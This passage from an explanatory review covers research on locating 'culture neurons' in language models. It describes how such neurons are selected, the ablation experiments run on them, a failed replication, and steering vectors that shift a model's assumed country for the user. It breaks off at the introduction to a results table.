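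The direct way to do this would be to switch off one neuron at a time and record how the probability of the right answer changes. Gemma 3 12B has 737,280 MLP neurons, and CULNIG also considers 393,216 units in the attention blocks, so each question would need more than a million runs. A gradient gives an estimate for all of them at once. Let $q_n$ be the neuron's value at one token and $P(q_n)$ the probability of the right answer given that value. If the probability changed along a straight line as the value moved to zero, it would end at

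$$P(0) \approx P(q_n) - q_n\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial q_n}$$

Rearranging gives the attribution score, which is a first-order estimate of the probability lost by zeroing the neuron:

$$s_n = q_n\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial q_n} \approx P(q_n) - P(0)$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60, and a neuron has a value of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.05. The neuron's score is the product of the two, 0.10, so zeroing it should lower the probability to about 0.50. A neuron with a value of −2.0 and a gradient of −0.05 gets the same score, although a count of positive activations would leave it out. A negative score means that zeroing the neuron should make the right answer more likely.

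The estimate is less accurate the more the probability curve bends between the neuron's value and zero. It also scores each neuron separately, so if two neurons supply the same information and either is enough, both can have low scores even though zeroing them together would change the answer.

For each question, CULNIG keeps a neuron's highest score over all the tokens in the prompt, so low scores on other tokens do not count against a neuron that matters only at the word "Nowruz". It then adds up these scores over all questions, weighting each by the probability the model gave to the right answer. Yamamoto and colleagues reason that confident correct answers provide more reliable information.

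The questions a model is surest of still have little influence on which neurons are selected, because its probability for the right answer hardly responds to small changes. For a given effect on the right answer's logit (its score before conversion into a probability), the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability. Multiplying by the weight $p$ gives $p^2(1-p)$, so a question answered with a probability of 0.99 contributes about a fifteenth as much as one answered with a probability of two-thirds. The selected neurons may therefore reflect knowledge the model is moderately sure of more than what it knows best.

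To find culture-general neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues take the top 1% of MLP neurons and the top 0.2% of attention units over questions about all 16 countries and regions in BLEnD. For culture-specific neurons, they score the questions about one country only, take the top 0.3%, and compare each neuron's score for that country with its scores for the others:

$$z_n^c = \frac{s_n^c - \mu_n}{\sigma_n}$$

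Here $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's scores across the 16 countries. The method removes neurons with a $z$ below 0.5. This threshold is lenient, because a neuron that mattered equally for eight countries and not at all for the other eight would have a $z$ of 1 for each of the first eight, and so could count as specific to all of them. If its firing rates followed the same pattern, its ConAct margin would be zero.

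### Controls for language, question format and country names

A neuron can score highly for a culture without having much to do with it. Most obviously, it may respond to the culture's language instead, because texts about a culture are often in its own language. In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined how the two interact by asking eight models everyday questions based on BLEnD in different languages. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian than in English. They scored slightly lower on questions about Iran in Persian.

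Ying and colleagues then recorded the five most active neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and calculated what share of them were active only when the question was not in English. Where the local language had helped, this share was usually higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States, though not for Spanish. Language and topic both affect which neurons are active, so texts in Chinese about China can't show which of the two a neuron responds to.

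Namazifard and Galke try to separate culture neurons from language neurons by subtraction. They find language neurons by applying LAPE to 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. To find culture neurons, they apply CAPE to 10 million tokens per culture from MUREL, a collection they built from 69 existing datasets. MUREL contains 85.2 million tokens in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. It includes proverbs, idioms, literature, social norms and answers to values surveys. Namazifard and Galke turned some survey items into statements such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life).

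If $C_m$ is the set of neurons selected for culture $m$ and $L_k$ the set selected for its language, the "pure" culture neurons are those in the first set but not the second:

$$P_m = C_m \setminus L_k$$

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure in this sense. Namazifard and Galke conclude that much cultural information can be separated from language, though they acknowledge that the two overlap.

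The subtraction can leave in language neurons and remove cultural ones. A neuron that just misses the 1% cut-off for language stays in the pure set even if it responds mainly to language. MUREL also includes dialects, slang and levels of politeness, so a neuron that responds to informal German could count as cultural but not linguistic because Wikipedia contains little slang. The Persian Wikipedia has many articles about Iran, so some neurons the method removes as linguistic may be cultural.

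Keeping the language constant avoids some of these problems. Zhao and colleagues use the English translations of CVQA's questions and answer options for every culture, and record activations only on questions the model answers correctly. A neuron that responds to Marathi grammar then has nothing to respond to, although it might still react to the name of a dish or the writing on a shop sign. They acknowledge that this control narrows culture to something closer to visual knowledge and leaves out how people practise culture through language.

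CULNIG also uses English questions, which leaves two other confounds. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model must read the options and produce a letter in the right format, and neurons that help with this would score highly whatever the topic. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore create a control version of each prompt that leaves out the question. For "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?", the control contains only the four snacks and the instructions for answering. They subtract each neuron's score on the controls from its score on the full prompts.

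The remaining confound is the country's name, which appears in every BLEnD question. A neuron that only passed on the word "Iran" would help the model answer questions about Iran without encoding any knowledge about the country. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that some culture-linked sparse autoencoder features also respond mainly to country names and nationality words.

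To identify such neurons, Yamamoto and colleagues used ChatGPT to write a dataset called CountryRC (country reading comprehension). In one problem, Matthew applies for internships in two countries and hears back from only one, and the model must say where he worked. The answer is always a country named in the passage, so the task requires no cultural knowledge. Each country has 50 problems, half for selecting neurons and half for testing. CULNIG removes any candidate among the top 1% of neurons on these problems.

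The filter seems to have worked, since models with their culture-general neurons switched off still answered almost all the CountryRC test problems correctly. It may also have removed some neurons it should have kept, because the same neuron could pass on a country's name in one context and help retrieve facts about the country in another.

### Where the selected neurons are

The methods disagree about location, and the choice of score can matter even when the model and the questions stay the same.

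| Selection method | Input | Models | Where most selected neurons are |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | Texts in six languages | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B | Upper layers; also the lowest layers in Llama 2 |
| CULNIG | English questions | Six models of 8 to 27 billion parameters | Shallow to middle MLP layers |
| Firing-rate methods generally | English questions with images | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with a similar pattern in Pangea 7B | Layer 0 and layers 6 to 8, of 28 |
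| Entropy across cultures | English questions with images | LLaVA 1.6 7B | Earliest and latest layers |
| MAD | English questions with images | LLaVA 1.6 7B | Layers 15 to 24, of 32 |
| ConAct | English questions with images | LLaVA 1.6 7B | Spread thinly, with relatively more in layers 0 to 6 |

Namazifard and Galke interpret the concentration in upper layers as a sign that these layers encode higher-level meaning. Their search may have included only about a fifth of the MLP neurons in Qwen2.5 7B. They list 100,352 neurons for this model, but the figures Zhao and colleagues give for the vision-language version, which has the same number of layers, imply about 530,000.

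The CAPE study also found no pure culture neurons shared by all six cultures, and interprets this as evidence that cultural representations are highly specific. But CAPE's selection method makes that result almost inevitable, because it keeps only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and a neuron that fires equally often for all six cultures has the highest possible entropy. The general version of CULNIG can find shared neurons because it doesn't require a neuron's scores to differ between countries.

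With that version, Yamamoto and colleagues selected 8,087 culture-general neurons in Gemma 3 12B, less than 1% of the total. They also selected between 2,101 and 3,041 culture-specific neurons for each of eight countries, and these had a similar distribution across layers. The top-scoring neuron for Iran was in layer 8 of 48, and the one for South Korea was in layer 13.

Even the top neurons mattered for only some questions. The highest-scoring culture-general neuron had a positive score on 29% of the questions examined, and the top Iranian neuron on 38% of those about Iran. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that such neurons encode particular pieces of knowledge rather than a general signal that a question concerns a certain culture. If they are right, amplifying a single "Iran neuron" is unlikely to make a model assume its user is Iranian.

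Which neurons are selected also depends heavily on the questions used. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the procedure with NormAd's stories about etiquette instead of BLEnD, they selected 7,989 neurons, of which 1,347 (about one in six) were also in the BLEnD set. Two random sets of this size would share fewer than 100, so the overlap is not due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues give conflicting summaries of where culture-linked neurons cluster in the vision-language models. In the introduction, they describe concentrations in "mid-to-late layers", but in the results section they place the clusters in early to middle layers. The detailed counts for Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea support the results section. In the abstract, they say only that the clustering depends on the model, which is the safest summary given how different LLaVA looks.

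Translating questions into English to control for language may not remove every trace of the original language. Zhao and colleagues pooled the Spanish-speaking countries and found that the selected neurons in Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea were unusually concentrated in layers 0 to 5, even though every question was in English. They suggest that these neurons respond to cues associated with the language or the region.

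### The failed replication

Yamamoto and colleagues tried to reproduce the CAPE results in Gemma 3 12B using the published code. They found the selected neurons in the same places as the original study had, with those for Chinese, for example, concentrated in deeper layers. Ablating all the neurons selected with MUREL, including those shared with language, raised perplexity most on texts from the matching culture. However, they could not reproduce the effect of the pure culture neurons, as ablating only those made little difference.

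The number of pure neurons also varied widely. Only 60 of 412 Danish culture neurons and 80 of 477 German ones remained after the subtraction, compared with 2,462 of 3,897 Chinese ones. Over all six cultures, 51% were pure, close to the original average of 56.7%, but two-thirds of the pure neurons were Chinese. An average can therefore suggest that language and culture are separate even when they hardly are for some of the cultures included.

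Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most neurons selected with MUREL are really language neurons. They cite research suggesting that models convert languages into a shared representation in early layers, process meaning in the middle layers, and convert the result back into a particular language near the end. If so, neurons in the earliest and latest layers might respond to characteristic token patterns rather than cultural content.

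Other findings make this plausible. In *LangFIR* (2026), removing language-specific features from Llama 3.1 8B generally did more damage in later layers, and only to the language concerned. English was an exception, with almost no effect in most layers. Yamamoto and colleagues asked their benchmark questions in English, and ablating the neurons found with CAPE barely affected the answers, as would be expected if most of those neurons were for processing other languages.

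But the hypothesis is untested, and it can't easily explain the results for LLaVA, where the entropy score selected neurons in the earliest and latest layers even though all the questions were in English. The score itself may favour those layers, whether or not the text varies in language.

Yamamoto and colleagues also mention the difference between activation-based and gradient-based scores. Firing rates ignore negative activations and average over every token, while CULNIG uses both signs and keeps only the token where a neuron matters most. The experiments with overlapping distributions show that ignoring negative values can cause important language neurons to be missed. No one has checked whether including negative values would also lead to culture neurons being selected from different layers.

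Another suggestion is that the two studies measured success differently, one by perplexity and the other by accuracy. This could explain why they disagree about how much the neurons matter, but not about where the neurons are, because both studies select their neurons before measuring the effect of ablating them.

The studies also used different versions of Gemma 3 12B. Namazifard and Galke used the pretrained version, and Yamamoto and colleagues used the version further trained to follow instructions. Settings such as the length of the input texts may also have differed. Running the replication on the pretrained version would test whether the model version explains the different results. To separate the effect of the score from that of the data, researchers could apply CAPE to BLEnD's English questions, or gradient attribution to MUREL.

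Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, provide some evidence about location without selecting neurons. They gave models a situation set in a named country, along with a false statement about how people there behave. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to use the model's internal state just before it began answering to predict whether it would reject the statement.

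Naming the country made no difference to the probe's predictions when the probe used early layers. It began to help slightly at layers 10 to 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layers 18 to 22 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B. Blocking the model's attention to the false statement in a few middle layers achieved most of the effect of blocking it in every layer, with 73% for layers 12 to 15 in Llama and 86% for layers 18 to 23 in Gemma.

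These results fit CULNIG's account better than CAPE's, since they suggest that cultural information affects the answer well before the upper layers. They don't show where the model stores its knowledge of a country, because the model could retrieve that knowledge at the country's name in earlier layers and move it to the answer position later.

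## What happens when those neurons are switched off

In an ablation experiment, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without the selected neurons switched off, and compare the answers. To switch the neurons off, they prepare a mask, a list with a 0 for each selected neuron and a 1 for every other neuron. While the model runs, the code multiplies each neuron's gate output by its number in the mask. Multiplying by 0 removes the neuron's whole term from the MLP's sum on every token.

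Setting a neuron to zero can remove activity unrelated to the culture being studied. Suppose a neuron stays near 2.0 on ordinary text and rises to 2.5 on questions about Iran. Zeroing it removes 2.5, of which only 0.5 is specific to Iran. Mean replacement instead sets the neuron to its average on general text (here 2.0), which removes only the 0.5.

Mean replacement can do more damage than zeroing. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested both as ways to stop Llama 3.2 3B from recognising one class of text. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream in the second-to-last layer, and they altered 30% of them at once. With encyclopedia topics as the classes, zeroing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 5.2, from 7.0 to 12.2, and mean replacement raised it by between 7.4 and 8.8. With news topics, zeroing raised it by 5.8 and mean replacement by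 between 20.7 and 23.3. This may be because averaging each coordinate separately can create a combination of values that no real text produces.

The culture studies in this section all set the chosen neurons to zero and compare the damage with that from zeroing randomly chosen neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues average this control over ten random draws, but Zhao and colleagues use one random mask for all their cultures.

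Zhao and colleagues also measure how specific each mask is by comparing its effect on the culture it came from with its average effect on the other cultures.

### Damage to the target culture

Zhao and colleagues grouped CVQA's country-language pairs into 25 cultures. They used half the questions to select neurons and the other half to test the effect of switching them off. Each mask switched off 1% of the MLP neurons. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the flip rate.

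| Model | Selection method | Accuracy, target culture | Accuracy, other cultures | Flip rate, target culture | Flip rate, other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MAD | −4.64 | −1.31 | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Firing rate alone | +0.96 | +1.07 | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Pangea 7B | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | 13.0% | 7.3% |
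| LLaVA 1.6 7B | ConAct | −1.39 | −0.63 | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | Entropy | −4.43 | −4.44 | 11.4% | 11.3% |

ConAct's masks in Qwen2.5-VL came closest to isolating culture-specific neurons. They lowered scores by 5.52 points on the target culture, compared with 0.64 on other cultures and 0.19 for the random mask. In LLaVA, the most damaging masks came from the entropy score and lowered scores equally for every culture, so the neurons they switched off mattered for the test as a whole.

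In Qwen2.5-VL, switching off the neurons that fired most often changed about one answer in six, but accuracy rose slightly. For ConAct, 12.6% of answers changed and accuracy fell by 5.5 points, so at most about 9% of answers went from right to wrong.

Even the successful masks left most of the model's ability intact. Qwen2.5-VL's median accuracy across cultures was about 60% before ablation, so a loss of 5.5 points leaves it far above the 25% expected from guessing. Most cultures have only 100 to 200 test questions, so a loss of that size is about 6 to 11 questions, and the average over 25 cultures is more reliable than the result for any one of them.

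Namazifard and Galke measured perplexity instead, on 100,000 held-out tokens for each of six cultures. In all four of their models, switching off a culture's neurons raised perplexity most on that culture's texts and had little effect on the others. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off only the "pure" culture neurons, those that were not also language neurons, produced about 76% of the increase from switching off all the culture neurons.

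The researchers conclude that much of the model's cultural knowledge is in neurons largely independent of language. But part of the 76% could still reflect damage to the model's language ability, and switching off the pure neurons had little effect in the attempted replication.

The share of an effect attributed to one group of neurons is hard to interpret because the effects of ablating different neurons don't add up. Yamamoto and colleagues split one set of neurons in Gemma 3 12B into two groups. Ablating one group lowered the BLEnD score by 9.0 points and ablating the other lowered it by 12.8, but ablating both lowered it by 26.3. Some neurons apparently compensate for the loss of others, so ablating one group alone can understate what it contributes.

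### Neurons that matter for every culture

Switching off culture-general neurons reduced accuracy the most. Yamamoto and colleagues selected these neurons using BLEnD questions about food, work and sport, then tested the ablated models on BLEnD questions about education, family and holidays. The table gives percent accuracy on the second set of questions and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of commonsense knowledge. Guessing scores 25% on BLEnD and 20% on CommonsenseQA.

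| Model | BLEnD, intact | BLEnD, culture-general neurons off | BLEnD, random neurons off | CommonsenseQA, intact | CommonsenseQA, culture-general neurons off | CommonsenseQA, random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 | 40.0 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 | 35.8 | 65.5 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
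| Phi-4 | 63.9 | 35.1 | 63.3 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 78.9 |
| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 | 35.5 | 57.6 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.9 |

In Gemma 3 12B, switching off less than 1% of the neurons removed two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing on BLEnD. Its score on CommonsenseQA fell by 4.6 points. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some CommonsenseQA questions need cultural knowledge, such as which island country is fond of ferrets (the expected answer is Great Britain).

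That explanation is implausible for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 24.8 points on CommonsenseQA when its culture-general neurons were switched off, compared with 3.9 points when random neurons were switched off. The same selection procedure therefore found neurons fairly specific to cultural questions in one model and neurons with a much broader role in Llama.

Switching off more neurons makes the effect less specific. When Yamamoto and colleagues raised the share of MLP neurons switched off in Gemma 3 12B from 1% to 2%, accuracy fell by only another 1.5 points on BLEnD, but by another 3.1 on CommonsenseQA and 4.1 on a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

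The effect also depends on the format of the test. Yamamoto and colleagues had the models write short answers to BLEnD questions in the language of each country or region. With the neurons switched off, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 42.8%, compared with 49.1% for random ablation. That is about a third of the loss on the multiple-choice questions. Because the wrong options in those questions are answers from other countries, the neurons may matter more for telling countries apart than for recalling a country's customs. However, the language changed along with the format, so this comparison isn't enough to confirm that. Llama's accuracy on the short answers fell by more than half, from 43.9% to 20.6%.

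Some of the selection steps were essential. Without the filter that excludes neurons that only pass on a country's name, ablation cut accuracy on the CountryRC reading problems from 100% to 0% in Llama 3.1 8B and to 0.13% in Phi-4. On BLEnD, that damage would have looked like a loss of cultural knowledge.

A high culture score doesn't guarantee that switching off a neuron will have much effect either. When Yamamoto and colleagues averaged each neuron's score over all tokens instead of taking its highest score, switching off the 8,151 neurons selected in Gemma 3 12B lowered the model's BLEnD score by only 4.7 points.

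### Damage to related cultures

Yamamoto and colleagues switched off the culture-specific neurons of eight countries in turn. Each time, they ranked all 16 countries and regions in BLEnD by how much accuracy they lost, with 1 for the largest loss, and then averaged the ranks over the six models. Switching off the Mexican neurons lowered accuracy most for Mexico (average rank 1.17), followed by Spain (3.83). Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered it most for Spain (2.00), followed by the United Kingdom (3.17) and Mexico (4.33).

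They interpret this as a sign that historically or geographically related cultures share neurons. The full set of ranks gives mixed support. Spain had an average rank of 3.67 when the Chinese neurons were off, so switching those off hurt performance on questions about Spain slightly more than switching off the Mexican ones. Questions about Spain may simply be easy to disrupt.

Mexico is better evidence because it ranked around tenth when the Chinese or British neurons were off and much closer to the top when the Spanish ones were off. West Java is the clearest case, with an average rank of 2.00 when the Indonesian neurons were off and no better than 5.33 when any other country's were off.

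Being in the same region made less difference in Asia than in Europe. With the Spanish neurons switched off in Gemma 3 12B, other European countries had an average rank of 5.67 and the rest of the world 9.44. With the Indonesian neurons switched off, other Asian countries averaged 8.97 and the rest of the world 9.00.

The vision-language experiments also suggest that Spanish-speaking countries share some neurons. Zhao and colleagues selected neurons separately for seven of these countries in Qwen2.5-VL. Switching off Chile's neurons changed 12.0% of the answers about Chile, but switching off one country's neurons often changed 7.5 to 12% of the answers about another. The average across all 25 cultures was only 4.3%. In some cases, the effect on accuracy was more specific to one country. Switching off Mexico's neurons lowered accuracy on Mexico by 6.8 points, or 11 of its 162 questions.

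Some of this spillover is expected, since Spain and Mexico share many answers in BLEnD, but it limits what ablation can do. If a model stores a shared custom only once, switching off the neuron could not remove it for Mexico alone.

Spillover can also reach unrelated cultures. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the neurons selected for Indonesia lowered BLEnD scores for every country and region. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that these neurons help the model do the task itself.

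### Etiquette and values

The link between a country's neurons and its own questions was much weaker on NormAd, the test of etiquette. Accuracy did not consistently fall most on stories set in the country whose neurons were switched off. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that culture-specific neurons capture less about etiquette and values than about everyday facts, which makes sense because they selected the neurons with factual questions. NormAd also has only about 35 stories per country, so one changed answer moves a country's accuracy by almost 3 points, and this noise could easily hide a modest effect.

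Ablating the culture-general neurons did affect etiquette. In Gemma 3 12B, it lowered accuracy on NormAd from 58.5% to 52.0%, while ablating random neurons lowered it to 57.6%. Yamamoto and colleagues also ablated the neurons they had selected with NormAd, to see whether the same neurons serve both facts and etiquette. They tested etiquette on the half of NormAd they had not used to select those neurons.

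| Neurons switched off in Gemma 3 12B | Number | Loss on BLEnD (points) | Loss on NormAd (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected with BLEnD only | 6,740 | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Selected with NormAd only | 6,642 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Selected with both | 1,347 | 9.0 | 1.3 |

Yamamoto and colleagues take these results as evidence that knowledge and values can share neurons and are not separable. The neurons selected only with BLEnD support the claim that they can share neurons, since switching these off also lowers scores on etiquette. But switching off the neurons selected only with NormAd lowers scores more on etiquette than on facts, which suggests that knowledge and values are at least partly separate. Yamamoto and colleagues attribute the small loss on BLEnD to irrelevant neurons that were included because NormAd covers a narrow subject. That could explain the loss on BLEnD, but not the 4.9-point loss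 on etiquette.

On WorldValuesBench, switching off the culture-general neurons lowered the score in four models and raised it in two, from 65.0 to 66.5 in Phi-4 and from 58.0 to 59.2 in Falcon3 10B. The benchmark gives partial credit for close answers, so a damaged model could score higher by choosing answers nearer the middle of the scale, without predicting any country's values better.

Zhao and colleagues also found that switching off the neurons for the Marathi questions raised accuracy on those questions by 4.0 points, and that switching off the Urdu neurons raised accuracy on the Tamil questions by 3.7. They suggest that some selected neurons carry misleading cues, so ablation works like pruning. But each gain comes from four questions, and the comparison within India covers 36 combinations of neurons and test questions, so chance could produce a few gains of this size.

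### What a fall in accuracy proves

If ablating the selected neurons lowers accuracy much more than ablating random ones, the selected neurons contribute to the model's answers on that test, but how they contribute is less certain. They might store facts about a country, or they might help the model compare the options or connect the country's name with the rest of the question. Llama's drop in accuracy on CommonsenseQA shows that neurons important for cultural questions need not be mainly cultural.

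Random neurons are a weak comparison because most have little effect on any given test. A stricter control would switch off the same number of neurons that score highly for an unrelated subject, such as chemistry. If that lowered BLEnD accuracy just as much, the original drop would be little evidence that the culture neurons are specific to culture.

A fall in accuracy also doesn't mean the model becomes neutral or gives a better answer. Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL a picture of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery. The model chose the right answer when intact and when random neurons were switched off, but the entropy and ConAct masks each led it to a different wrong answer. On the multiple-choice version of BLEnD, every new error replaces one country's custom with another's.

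These experiments also don't show that switching off neurons removes a value or a default assumption from a model. WorldValuesBench doesn't test which values a model expresses as its own, and BLEnD can't show which country a model would assume, because every question names one.

Ablation could remove the facts associated with a default but leave the default itself. In the emergency number example, ablating neurons linked to the United States might stop the model from recalling 911, while it still answers as if the user were American. Only questions that name no country could show whether this had happened.

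### Neurons with several functions

Switching off a neuron removes everything it does. The previous section's imaginary neuron has gate outputs between 1 and 2 on Persian text and between 3 and 4 on German. Zeroing it to weaken the model's German would also remove whatever it contributes to Persian. Neurons with several functions, which researchers call polysemantic, are one likely cause of spillover.

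Haider and colleagues propose to switch off a neuron only when its activation is in the range typical of the target. They calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its values on examples of the target, and set it to zero only within

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

If the imaginary neuron's values on German text have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the range is 3.0 to 4.0. The neuron is then switched off on German text but works normally on Persian text.

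Their experiments test text classification rather than culture. They again alter coordinates of the residual stream instead of MLP neurons, switching off 30% of the coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B and 50% in a fine-tuned GPT-2, an older and smaller model. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost on the target class and on the other classes.

| Model and task | Target, full ablation | Target, range only | Other classes, full ablation | Other classes, range only |
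|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

Restricting the ablation to a range hardly weakened its effect on the target and reduced spillover in all four cases. It also did less general damage. For encyclopedia topics in Llama, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 7.9, compared with 12.2 without the restriction. But only the GPT-2 result looks like precise removal, since Llama still lost between 48 and 66 points on the classes that the ablation was meant to leave intact.

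Results in Llama are no better because the ranges overlap too much. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between classes as often limited, but their figures vary widely. When they compared pairs of emotions in Llama, the overlap was below 25% in only 4% of comparisons and above 75% in 42%. Encyclopedia topics were easier to separate, with 27% of comparisons below 25% overlap and 24% above 75%. Related cultures might be at least as hard to separate as emotions, particularly where they share customs.

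A gentler version of the method fully suppresses values near the middle of the range and partly suppresses those near its edges. On encyclopedia topics, this reduced Llama's accuracy losses on the other classes to between 11 and 31 points. The target class usually still lost most of its accuracy, but in one case it lost only 24 points.

Researchers would also have to decide which tokens to measure when applying ranges to culture neurons. A neuron that matters only at the word "Nowruz" may have ordinary values in the rest of a sentence about Iran. A range calculated from the whole sentence would mostly cover those ordinary values, so the ablation would also switch off the neuron on unrelated text.

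Haider and colleagues also compared range-based ablation with steering in a middle layer of Llama. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations on the target class and on the other classes, and they applied it with a strength of −2 to push the model away from the target. For most classes, steering removed the target about as well as range-based ablation but raised perplexity much more. For one class it had almost no effect, which they interpret as a sign that the class has no clear direction.

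A preliminary test combined the two methods by steering only the coordinates whose current values were in the target's range. This had a similar effect on the target to ordinary steering but raised perplexity much less. The range condition makes the steering depend on the input, because the model's activations determine which parts of the vector to apply.

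## Steering vectors and what they do to cultural answers

Steering can make a model answer, at least in part, as if its user lived in a particular country. Switching neurons off can't do this, though it can weaken what the model knows about the country. To steer a model, researchers run it on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they mention that the user lives in Turkey, and subtract its average activations on the prompts without the mention from those on the prompts with it. Adding this difference to the model's activations while it answers a new question changes the answer roughly as the mention would.

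### How to build a vector

The method grew out of activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it continued a different text. In the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

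Any two prompts also differ in accidental ways, such as their length. Contrastive activation addition, which followed in 2024, therefore averages over many pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

Here $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the prompts with and without the property, and $h(x)$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer, often taken at the prompt's last token.

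The subtraction matters because a model's activations are not centred on zero. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (10, 4) on plain questions and (10.2, 5) on the same questions with "I live in Turkey" in front. The difference is (0.2, 1), where the second number is larger because the added sentence changed it more. Without the subtraction, the vector would be (10.2, 5), which is dominated by the first number even though that number is high for every text.

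*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of subtracting the average activation on general text from a steering vector. The researchers built vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and checked which words each vector promoted. Without the subtraction, all three vectors had the same top five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". With it, the fantasy vector promoted "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

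Researchers then choose a layer, a steering strength and the tokens that receive the vector. Most try many layers and strengths and keep the combination that works best. If they pick it using the test questions, the result will look somewhat better than it would on new questions. Strengths are hard to compare between studies because some researchers rescale the vector to length 1 and others keep its original length. Some newer methods build the vector from sparse autoencoder features instead of plain averages.

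### The gap between stated and unstated context

GPT-4o's orange pumpkin is one example of a wider pattern, which Veselovsky and colleagues measured with 11,974 two-option questions about the United States, France, Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh. Some are about which of two names the user is more likely to have, or whether the user more likely lives in Chicago or Istanbul. Others are about food, traditions and laws, including some from CulturalBench with the country names removed.

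The gap is the difference between a model's score on questions asked in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and its score on the same questions asked in Turkish with nothing else to indicate the country. The gap was 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 in the 27-billion-parameter version. In Llama 3.1 it was 37 points at 8 billion parameters and 20 at 70 billion. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual.

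Because the two scores come from different languages, the gap also includes any general weakness in the local language, which could account for part of the Bengali figure. A low score without context isn't always a fault. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when the prompt gave no context, which is sensible when a user asks where they live.

Putting a single word such as "baguette", "lira" or "matryoshka" in front of the question greatly reduced the gap in every model and language. A small change to the activations might also be enough to make models switch.

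### Finding the layers with activation patching

Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find where such a change might work. They ran Gemma 2 9B on a source prompt and saved the vector at the prompt's last token after a given layer. Then they ran the model on a target prompt, replaced the vector at that prompt's last token after the same layer with the saved one, and recorded the answer.

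In one example, the target prompt is in English and says that a common name here is "(1) George" or "(2) Sergey". Left alone, the model picks George. The source prompt is the Russian translation, with the options labelled A and B. The different labels help to show what the saved vector carries:

- If the model still answers 1, the saved vector had no lasting effect. This happens in early layers, because later attention layers read the English prompt again and overwrite what was copied.
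- If it answers B, the vector already contained the finished answer to the source prompt. This happens in late layers.
- If it answers 2, the vector changed the choice but left the model to express it in the target prompt's own labels.

The third outcome became much more likely at layer 23 of 42 and dropped off at layer 30. The same layers stood out, with a stronger effect, when the source prompt differed from the target by stating the country instead of by its language. Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that both kinds of cue work through a shared mechanism.

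In this example, Sergey is the second option in both prompts, so the copied vector might encode only "choose the second option" and nothing about Russia. Using different labels in the two prompts doesn't rule this out, but changing the order of the options between them would. The steering experiments are better evidence because their vectors are averaged over many questions and come from prompts with unnumbered options.

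### Steering the default country

Veselovsky and colleagues built a vector for each culture from questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". They made three versions of each vector. The first used English prompts and the second used prompts in the local language, both from all four sets of questions. The third used only the translated questions about names. They say they added the vector only to newly generated tokens, but it presumably also acted on the prompt's last token, since the first word of an answer such as "Istanbul" depends on that token.

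The table shows the percentage of answers that fitted the user's culture. Guessing would give 50%.

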